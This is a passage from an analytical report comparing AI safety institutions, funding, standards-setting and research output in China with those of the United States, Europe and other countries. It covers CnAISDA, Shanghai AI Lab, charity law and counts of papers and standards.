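| Loss of control | largely absent from laboratories' priorities, gaining attention in some safety institutions | starting to enter a debate that used to be about public safety and social stability |
| Best subject for cooperation | misuse for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons | methods and benchmarks for evaluation |

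The two accounts mostly describe different institutions. Graylin's findings concern the companies that sell models and the officials who regulate them, while Triolo writes mainly about evaluators and research institutes. In his account, Shanghai AI Lab builds much of the technical tooling for testing, while Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work out which risks to test for and why. The safety institutions that Graylin mentions as an exception are probably much the same ones. Both accounts can be right, because evaluators can improve while developers show little interest in using them.

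Triolo and Graylin disagree about the government. Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech and called for safeguards against loss of control to improve faster as AI advances. Triolo considers Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking, while Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to gain little traction with Chinese officials. Triolo's view gained support within two months, when the internet regulator warned of models escaping from test environments and TC260 published Framework 3.0. But these are statements, and they don't show what officials spend their time enforcing, which was Graylin's point.

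Labenz got the impression that large companies with established businesses do more safety work than start-ups, perhaps because they have more to lose. Senior staff at one large company insisted to him that they cared about catastrophic risks, and said they had an AI agent that reports daily on the American safety debate. He thinks start-ups are mostly racing to catch up. Some may assume that any serious danger would already have appeared in American models with the same abilities. That assumption is weaker when Chinese models are only a few months behind, because there is less time for an incident to happen with the American models first.

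Some of Graylin's contacts argued that American chip restrictions harm safety because laboratories short of computing power skimp on testing. This is plausible, but the laboratories also want the chips for training, and more computing power would help safety only if they used some of it for testing.

The description of safety as compliance fits the largest developers less well than it did in July. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, with independent evaluations of frontier risks. No major Chinese AI company had done this before. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model. Thorbecke, a columnist and self-described sceptic, doubts that the trend will be enough.

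### A developer that tests its rivals

Shanghai AI Lab trains its own models and evaluates those of others. Triolo thinks training models makes the lab better at evaluating them. Outside testers can often only send a model questions and read the answers. Engineers who train large models also know how to examine a model's internal activity and the copies saved during training, and how benchmark questions can leak into training data. At WAIC, the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a testing process that covers ability, safety and the behaviour of agents throughout a model's life.

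Zhou also introduced a popular idea in Chinese AI safety, the "45-degree line", in a 2024 speech. The idea is that a model's capability and safety should improve at the same rate, which would form a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Labenz found that few people in China dispute that their models are below the line, with safety lagging capability. The idea doesn't specify what a developer should do in that case, so a laboratory that both develops models and researches safety can respond by doing more safety research without slowing its model development.

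The laboratory's double role also creates a conflict of interest, because Alibaba or DeepSeek would have good reason not to give an unreleased model to a competitor. Without early access, the laboratory can test an open-weight model only after its public release. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal power to demand early access, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. Its evaluations are useful research, but for now developers can ignore them.

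### CnAISDA, a network without its own staff

CnAISDA shows that a Chinese safety body can have considerable seniority without many resources. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, traced its history through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. Chinese researchers began publicly discussing a national institute in June 2024. Over the following months, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be bidding for the role, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. The network debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

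CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. By combining existing institutions, the government avoided choosing a winner among them. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide support services or represent the "development" half of the association's name.

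The people in the network are much more impressive than the organisation itself. They include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Yao and Xue have publicly warned about extreme risks from AI. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is the network's main public spokesperson. But people like these have other jobs. If ten of them each gave the network half a day a week, it would have the equivalent of one full-time employee.

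In October 2025, AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. Its relationship with the government was unclear, although an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed that the government backed it. A year later, ChinaTalk still described it as a network of people employed by other institutions.

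Its main function is to represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes and to advise the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't test models itself. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause catastrophes, but setting them would take technical staff.

Since then, CnAISDA has mostly taken part in meetings and issued pledges. At WAIC in July 2025 it hosted panels with foreign experts and reissued the company safety commitments of December 2024, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek had signed the first version but did not join the second. The network also took part in WAIC in 2026. Tsinghua University announced that the network would continue to advance research on evaluating frontier AI, promote safety standards and support international dialogue. The research and standards work go beyond diplomacy,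 but the network's members already do both under their own names.

Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA to matter mainly by raising the standing of its members. They think a speech by Xi in 2025 may already reflect the group's influence, but this is hard to test because several members had access to the government long before the network existed. They also suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. A budget for testing would be evidence of a stronger commitment.

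### Charity and foreign money

Nick Corvino's October 2026 study for ChinaTalk argues that the main obstacle to AI safety work in China is a lack of resources, as independent organisations have "basically no money". He estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and expects the total to pass $1 billion in 2027 as Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic went public in November 2026.

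Corvino's range gives only a rough idea of scale, because the top is more than twice the bottom, but that scale is believable. Redwood Research, a single American nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

There is no equivalent estimate for China. *Giving China 2024*, a survey by Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the data company Yishan Data, put national donations at 151 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in 2023, according to EconoTimes. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, but the survey doesn't list AI safety separately. Some of that money, or of the larger sum for education, may well reach university groups that study safety. The figures therefore cannot prove Corvino's claim that independent groups have almost nothing.

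Americans gave $557 billion to charity, about 27 times what Chinese donors gave in the same year. Western philanthropy for AI safety equals roughly 0.04 to 0.11 percent of the American total. If Chinese donors gave the same share of their total, AI safety would receive only $9 million to $23 million a year, even with equal interest in the subject.

Individuals supplied 67 percent of giving in the United States but only 22 percent in China, where companies supplied 77 percent. In dollars, American individuals gave about 80 times as much as Chinese individuals. The gap in individual giving is probably the more important one for AI safety, because the Western field began with a few wealthy people who funded work that most others thought eccentric. China's 539 billionaires have about a quarter of the wealth of their American counterparts, but one or two of them could finance a sizable field.

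China's 2016 Charity Law discourages donors from funding AI safety. It gave charities a clearer legal status but placed them under close government supervision. It also requires charitable work to follow the Communist Party's leadership, wording that EconoTimes dates to a 2023 amendment. Donors tend to choose education and health, which the state has already approved. Corvino also heard that corruption scandals had made people reluctant to give.

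Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap. Under the Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, a foreign nonprofit must register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and public-security authorities oversee the system. Money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account. ChinaTalk cites research by Shawn Shieh, of the British charity ODI, finding that after the law many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad to getting the same share at home.

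In March 2025 the United States added another barrier by putting BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the organisations on it. The listing permits non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage that too.

### The state and the market

That leaves the state as the main funder. The largest institutions that work on AI safety in China, such as Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and CAICT, are all part of the government or backed by it. According to Corvino, none works primarily on safety. BAAI also trains models, and CAICT covers the whole information industry, so their total budgets would be a poor measure of safety spending even if they were public.

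State funding can outlast a donor's interest, and researchers close to the state can turn their findings into rules, as Zhou can through WG9. But researchers who depend on state funding will find it harder to spend years on a question that officials don't yet consider important. Western researchers worked on loss of control for years before governments took an interest.

Companies also pay for safety work, mostly to satisfy regulators. In *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, ChinaTalk found vendors charging 15,000 to 80,000 yuan ($2,000 to $11,000) to prepare the filing for a generative AI service. Some local governments reward companies that complete a filing, occasionally with millions of yuan. This public money can encourage compliance with content rules without funding research on frontier risks.

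One provider, BotSmart, claims that China's AI safety market was worth 89 billion yuan in 2024. ChinaTalk doubts BotSmart's figures, with good reason. If each of the more than 6,000 filings so far had cost 80,000 yuan, the total would be about 480 million yuan, or half a percent of the claimed market. The rest would have to come from other services, probably including a good deal of ordinary cybersecurity.

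There is a smaller market for more serious testing. Zhipu has used NetEase to test its models for dangerous abilities before release, and RealAI sells adversarial testing and studies loss of control. Concordia AI's paid assessment of DeepSeek and the outside evaluations of Tencent's Hy4 suggest this market is growing. The market can support people who test finished models, but few customers will pay for research with no immediate use.

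### How papers can multiply without new jobs

Concordia AI's 2026 report identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes. Universities can produce many more safety papers without creating any permanent safety jobs, because professors who already have salaries, computers and doctoral students who need publications can switch to AI safety.

If Chinese groups published 600 safety papers a year, each with six authors who spent 15 percent of their year on it, that would be 540 person-years of work, yet every author could be a student or a professor with other duties. If the same people spent 30 percent of their time on safety the next year, output could double with no new staff.

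Laboratories that work on both safety and capabilities can also move people between the two. An engineer who improves Shanghai AI Lab's testing platform may be helping to make models both safer and more capable. The laboratory could publish more safety papers by reassigning such engineers, and it would be hard to decide how many of them to count as safety staff.

A weakness of this system is that graduates may struggle to find jobs in safety. Corvino, who used to live in Beijing, met talented people who wanted to work on safety full time but found few jobs outside poorly funded doctoral programmes. He compares safety work in China to a hobby. If graduates leave for ordinary AI jobs, new students can keep the number of papers rising while the field loses its most experienced people. Some graduates may apply their safety training at companies, but they may have little time for it.

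Career concerns also affect which questions academics study. One professor with many safety publications told Labenz that colleagues don't discuss the probability of an AI catastrophe over lunch, and that *AI 2027*, an American scenario about runaway AI, was "too political". Cautious researchers can still do excellent technical work, but they are less likely to take up a subject that a hiring committee might find strange. Tsinghua opened its safety hub in July partly to widen the field. It plans to send students abroad and host foreign researchers, following the example of centres in Berkeley and London.

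New company safety departments don't necessarily bring new safety jobs. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a ByteDance unit that grew out of a data team set up in 2023. The unit finds, generates and cleans training data and evaluates its quality, so most of its staff probably don't work on frontier risks.

ByteDance's Alignment and Preparedness team, formed that autumn, is much closer to a dedicated safety group. *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, published in The News International, reports that the company's AI research unit, Seed, is recruiting ten researchers for the team. They will audit models throughout development and prepare for future risks. Seed has promised them computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams. The state-backed newspaper *The Paper* called the team the first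 such division at a Chinese frontier laboratory. These posts offer real careers in AI safety, but there are only ten, and Seed is also hiring in California. If each of the 20 key university groups produced just two doctoral graduates a year, there would be four candidates for every post, not counting applicants from abroad.

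## How the pace compares with the United States, Europe and others

The ten countries that publish the most AI safety research all produced more of it in 2024 than in 2019, and Europe has begun to issue standards for its AI law. China's growth alone therefore does not show that it has overtaken other countries or Europe. Standards are especially hard to compare, because a single authority numbers China's national standards, while nobody keeps an equivalent list for the United States.

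### Who writes the standards

The Chinese state plans and issues national standards itself, so a national total for China has a clear meaning once people agree on what to count.

Private associations and companies write most technical standards in the United States, and companies choose which ones to use. The federal government mainly adds voluntary guidance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sets out four tasks for an organisation (govern, map, measure and manage), and a companion document applies them to generative AI. CESI's July 2025 report lists several American technologies that became standards because so many people used them, including Nvidia's CUDA software for programming its chips and the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools. Industry associations can later submit such technologies for adoption as international standards.

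China and the United States can count similar engineering work very differently. China's series on connecting AI agents, which includes a part on tool use, added seven documents to its national count. The Model Context Protocol addresses much the same problem but adds nothing to any American count. Under Chinese counting rules, the American total would be close to zero. Counting every association's specifications would produce a large number with little bearing on safety.

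The number of organisations that use a document is a better guide to its importance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a McKinsey poll on what influences organisations' responsible-AI practices. A third named NIST's framework, 36 percent named the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and 43 percent named the EU's AI Act. So one voluntary American document can reach more organisations than a dozen narrow standards. The published answers include no Chinese standards, so the poll can't show how widely companies use them.

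A count of standards also excludes the rules that American state legislatures add. According to Stanford HAI, these legislatures passed a record number of AI bills while federal policy moved towards deregulation.

In the EU, the European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that support the AI Act. The Commission then checks whether each standard reflects the law, as its *General FAQ* explains. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The Commission has requested ten standards, according to CESI.

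These European standards and China's 2025 generative AI standard are formally voluntary, but following them is the easiest way to meet a legal requirement. NIST's framework has no such general link to a law.

### Europe's delays

The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, a new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026, the month when the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply. Even meeting that deadline would have left companies almost no time to prepare, and the timeline projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

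In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten their procedure. If a draft won enough support in the public consultation, they could skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. Chinese committees have made a similar trade-off by issuing quick guidance documents in place of full standards.

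The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

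Two other important standards are further behind. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity both entered public consultation on 7 May 2026. The risk management draft was about 15 months past the due date in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management*, which lists publication for 30 March 2027. The cybersecurity draft was about eight months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its publication for 12 January 2027.

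Europe took 41 months to go from the first request to its first standard with legal effect, EN 18286. China's generative AI standard took 25 months from its preliminary draft to the day it took effect. But from the public draft onward, the Chinese standard took about 17 months and EN 18286 only about a year, assuming its consultation opened in autumn 2025 as planned. Most of Europe's 41 months seem to have passed before it published a draft.

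The delays also affected the law. EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Chinese regulators avoided this problem for generative AI because companies could use TC260's technical document while the national standard was being prepared.

Europe's standards are no closer a match for frontier safety than China's. CEN-CENELEC's examples of high-risk AI are critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. The EU set its first detailed expectations for general-purpose models in a code of practice rather than a standard. According to CESI, the code's drafting groups covered the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce them, and companies' internal governance. The code is probably Europe's nearest counterpart to the frontier sections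 of TC260's governance framework, and a count of standards would leave out both.

### China's part in international standards

Judging by figures CESI gave in July 2025, China's influence on international AI standards looks modest or overwhelming depending on the organisation. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, SC 42, writes the best-known general standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. A group in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, writes standards for AI in multimedia.

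| | China | United States | EU | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standards led, out of 81 | 9 | 8 | 31 | 33 |
| Experts registered with the ISO/IEC committee | over 100 | over 400 | over 300 | not given |
| ITU multimedia AI standards led, out of 100 | 96 | 0 | 0 | South Korea 3, Brazil 1 |

The figure of 81 may include unfinished work, since three of China's nine were still in development. The EU's 31 are spread across 27 members, each with its own national standards body. That is about one per member on average, so China and the United States each led far more than a typical EU member.

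The United States had at least four times as many experts as China but led one fewer standard. The number of standards a country leads is a poor measure of its influence, because its experts can also change other people's drafts. Americans held the committee's chair and manager posts, Europeans led its group on trustworthiness, and China led the group on computational methods. The trustworthiness group's work is the closest to safety and includes a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems.

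China's near-monopoly at the ITU group covers subjects such as cloud platforms, network gateways and the evaluation of agents. It is good evidence that Chinese organisations put effort into writing international standards, but not that they set the rules for dangerous models.

### What each count of papers includes

No published source applies the same definition of frontier AI safety to every country. The two best international sources use much wider definitions than Concordia AI does.

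| Source | What counts as safety | Which papers | How a country gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | work relevant to severe risks that studies frontier models | preprints and published papers | a substantial Chinese contribution |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | a very broad range of safety, security and related topics | articles with English titles and abstracts | at least one author from an organisation there |
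| Stanford HAI | privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety | papers with certain keywords at six AI conferences | authors' affiliations |

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, trained a model to recognise safety articles in a database of hundreds of millions of publications. The Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* warns that the model sometimes picks the wrong articles, so the totals are estimates. The totals also leave out work published only in Chinese, which could lower China's numbers in particular.

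### Level, share and growth

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* gives totals for 2019 to 2024. The last column below is a rough estimate of each country's output in 2024 alone. It assumes that output grew at a steady rate and that the growth figure compares 2019 with 2024.

| Country | Papers, 2019–2024 | World share | Growth, 2019–2024 | Estimated papers in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
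| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 2,500 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 2,130 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 640 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 590 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 1,030 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 230 |

Over the whole period, the United States published about 75 percent more AI safety research than China. But Chinese output grew by about 36 percent a year and American output by about 11 percent, so by 2024 the gap was probably below 20 percent. At those rates, China would have overtaken the United States during 2025. India's output grew four times as fast as China's but was still only about half as large, so growth is a poor basis for ranking countries.

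The Observatory's estimate for China in 2024 is almost 180 papers a month, while Concordia AI's average for the year to spring 2025 was 26. Most of what the Observatory counts as Chinese safety research therefore falls outside Concordia AI's definition, and the American total must also include much work on topics other than weapons and loss of control. China and the United States could rank differently if the count covered only frontier safety research.

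Older editions of the Observatory's data are not a reliable guide to the trend. The edition for 2018 to 2023 gave the United States 30 percent of about 45,000 papers, or about 13,500. The current edition gives it 11,829, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, a much busier year. American output grew every year, so the Observatory must have changed its data or how it sorts papers. A still earlier edition, Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, gave American authors 58 percent of the most-cited papers, compared with 44 percent in the next edition and 30 percent now. That apparent decline may be mostly a change of method.

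### How much of each country's AI research is about safety

China published about 2.4 times as many AI papers as the United States in 2024. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, a newsletter's summary of the AI Index, puts China's share of the world's AI papers at 17.8 percent and the U.S. share at 7.3 percent. With about 85 percent as many safety papers as the United States, China would devote roughly a third as large a share of its AI research to safety.

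The gap used to be wider. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that safety made up 5 percent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 but only 1 percent of Chinese ones, a fifth of the American share. A rise from a fifth to a third would suggest that Chinese researchers had turned somewhat towards safety, but Concordia AI's figures don't establish whether they had.

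This evidence is weak, however, because the Observatory changed its method between editions. If American authors still had 30 percent of all safety papers, as in the previous edition, instead of 21 percent, the current Chinese share would be about a quarter of the American one, and nearly two thirds of the apparent shift would disappear. The safety counts and the totals for all AI papers also come from different sources with different rules.

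### The sudden reversal of 2025

Stanford HAI counted 812 responsible-AI papers from China in 2025 and 394 from the United States. A year earlier, the United States had led by 788 to 322. Singapore, with only about six million people, had 112 papers in 2025, the United Kingdom 103, Hong Kong 98 and South Korea 57. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, whereas Concordia AI includes research from Hong Kong universities in its work on China.

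The American figure fell by exactly half in one year, while the total for all countries rose 19 percent, from 1,278 to 1,521. American research itself seems unlikely to have halved so quickly. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. But China also had that lead in 2024, when the United States was still far ahead on this measure.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave 669 American and 268 Chinese papers for 2024. The 2026 edition raised these figures by 18 and 20 percent but kept the same world total, so the method of assigning papers to countries probably changed. Another such change could have affected the 2025 figures.

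Even so, China may well have taken the lead. If American output had stayed at 788, China's 812 would still have been slightly higher, and the Observatory's growth rates point to a crossover at about the same time. But the data do not support the claim that China now publishes twice as much as the United States. Stanford HAI could settle the matter by using one method to reassign the papers from both years to countries.

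The responsible AI category is also broad. It would include a study of bias in loan decisions, which is unlikely to help prevent a biological attack. Only 641 of the 1,521 papers in 2025, or 42 percent, fell under security and safety, and many of those probably dealt with ordinary attacks on models.

### Citations

The average American safety paper from 2019 to 2024 has 48 citations and the average Chinese one has 35, according to the Observatory. This comparison favours the United States because papers gather citations over time and a larger share of China's papers are recent.

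The Observatory's list of top-cited papers takes the most-cited tenth from each year to correct for age. The United States had 1,643 papers on the list and China had 916, but these were nearly the same share of each country's safety papers, at 13.9 percent for the United States and 13.5 percent for China.

In Britain, 12.7 percent of papers are top-cited. Singapore had 165 top-cited papers but isn't among the ten largest producers, so it published at most about 931 papers in total. Its rate is therefore at least about 18 percent, higher than that of either of the two leaders. Citations measure attention from other researchers, and a country whose researchers often cite one another can do well without influencing anyone abroad.

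Universities account for much of China's strength. Tsinghua had 145 top-cited papers, more than any other organisation in the world. Among companies, six of the ten with the most safety papers are American, with 1,331 papers, and three are Chinese, with 363. These totals count joint papers more than once, but the American lead is clearly much larger for companies than for the two countries as a whole.

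### Work that never becomes a paper

Every count omits the safety research that companies keep private. This probably lowers the American total more than the Chinese one, because American companies do more of this research. If companies in both countries finished two private studies for each one they published, the six American companies would have about 440 unpublished studies a year and the three Chinese companies about 120. Adding these would nearly double the estimated American lead over China in 2024. Nobody knows the true ratio, and it could differ between the two countries.

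Stanford HAI searches a set of conferences, so it misses safety work that companies publish elsewhere. This includes most system cards, which can report months of testing on one model, and frontier safety frameworks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

Some of this work changes what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Developers need tests of dangerous abilities to make that decision, not just academic papers on the subject. The closest Chinese case is Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

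American disclosure has large gaps too. According to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary of the AI Index, nearly all leading developers publish capability scores but few results on common responsible-AI benchmarks. Of the models compared, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had more than two such scores. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Scores varied widely among American companies, with IBM at 95 and xAI's Grok 3 at 14.

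These two measures leave out part of what a company discloses. A system card may include specialised hacking or biology tests that are not on a list of common benchmarks. The transparency index gives credit for information about training data and computing power, which shows little about how a model behaves under attack.

### Who can test, and who can stop a release

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, run their own tests for dangerous abilities in models. They began as research and testing bodies, not regulators, and relied on developers to give them access voluntarily. For the Kimi K3 comparison, this cooperation let them switch off the American models' system-level safeguards, which outsiders normally can't do.

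The EU's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. Under the 2026 amendments, when it supervises systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models, it can request information, inspect premises, fine companies and order them to withdraw a system from the market. But the amendments require the Commission to give the office enough money and permanent technical staff, presumably because legislators were not confident it would have them.

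China's internet regulator can hold up a public AI service until the company completes its filing, a power that few Western authorities have over chatbots. However, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, rather than the regulator, do the frontier testing.

Comparing total staff at those two Chinese bodies with totals at the foreign institutes would be misleading, because the Chinese bodies also do a great deal of other work. CnAISDA had no dedicated staff in October 2025, whereas Bengio and colleagues list nine people from UK AISI in the secretariat of their report alone.

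Singapore, Japan and South Korea also chose the institute model. They were among the nine countries that formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with the EU in November 2024, three months before CnAISDA's launch. China was not a founding member. The smaller members have far fewer frontier developers to test, so they use the network partly to share methods and results.

### Is China ahead?

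People who think China leads on AI governance can point to rules that apply before a service reaches the public, a growing set of national standards, and 812 papers against 394. CIW describes the rise in papers as a structural shift in Chinese research and expects it to give China more influence over future rules. Meanwhile, the US federal government has moved towards deregulation.

The argument that China is moving faster is strongest on binding rules for public AI services, where China is well ahead of the American federal government. The argument is weaker against Europe, where the AI Act is also binding and the AI Office can fine companies. China issued four AI safety standards in half a year, while only one of about ten European standards had legal effect by October 2026. China is therefore producing standards faster, but neither set deals mainly with frontier risks, so the speed matters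 little for those risks. Paper counts suggest that China and the United States publish similar amounts of AI safety research, and that China's output is growing faster within a much larger body of AI research.

Critics reply that China produces more documents than other countries but discloses less testing. The Chinese companies' low grades in the AI Safety Index and their lack of public safety frameworks support this. SemiAnalysis's finding that 3.6 percent of releases included a safety result is weaker support, because there is no comparable American figure.

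The critics are probably right about the best developers in each country. American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had public safety frameworks for years before Tencent published the first full system card from a major Chinese company. The size of the gap is unknown, and the American average includes companies that disclose very little. SemiAnalysis could measure the gap by auditing every American release over the same period and weighting each size and version as it did for the Chinese ones.

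China's lead in documents covers state-issued standards and ITU work on multimedia. China and the United States are about level in the ISO/IEC committee, and the United States has still produced more safety papers since 2019.

The table below shows the main measures side by side. An asterisk marks a figure that is not comparable with the others in its row, and a dash means no equivalent figure is available. The rows on papers use Germany in place of the EU, because adding up member countries' totals would count joint papers several times.

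| Measure | China | United States | EU | United Kingdom | Singapore, Japan, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official documents on AI safety | 4 national standards in the first half of 2025* | 2 main NIST guidance documents* | 1 standard with legal effect by October 2026* | – | – |
| Time from public draft to legal effect, one standard each | 17 months | – | about 12 months | – | – |
| ISO/IEC AI standards led, July 2025 | 9 | 8 | 31* (27 countries) | – | – |
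| ITU multimedia AI standards led, July 2025 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | South Korea 3, others 0 |
| Safety papers, broad definition, 2019–2024 | 6,772 | 11,829 | Germany 2,588 | 2,471 | Japan 931 |
| Growth in those papers | 365% | 66% | Germany 139% | 119% | Japan 130% |
| Share of a country's safety papers among the most cited | 13.5% | 13.9% | Germany 10.2% | 12.7% | Singapore at least 17.7% |
| Responsible-AI conference papers, 2025 | 812 | 394 | Germany 68 | 103 | Singapore 112, South Korea 57 |
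| Change in those papers since 2024 | +152%* | −50%* | – | – | – |
| Frontier safety papers, April 2026 | 57* | – | – | – | – |
| Model releases with a published safety result | 3.6%* | – | – | – | – |
| Dedicated staff at the national AI safety institute or network | none in October 2025 | yes | AI Office* (a regulator) | yes | – |
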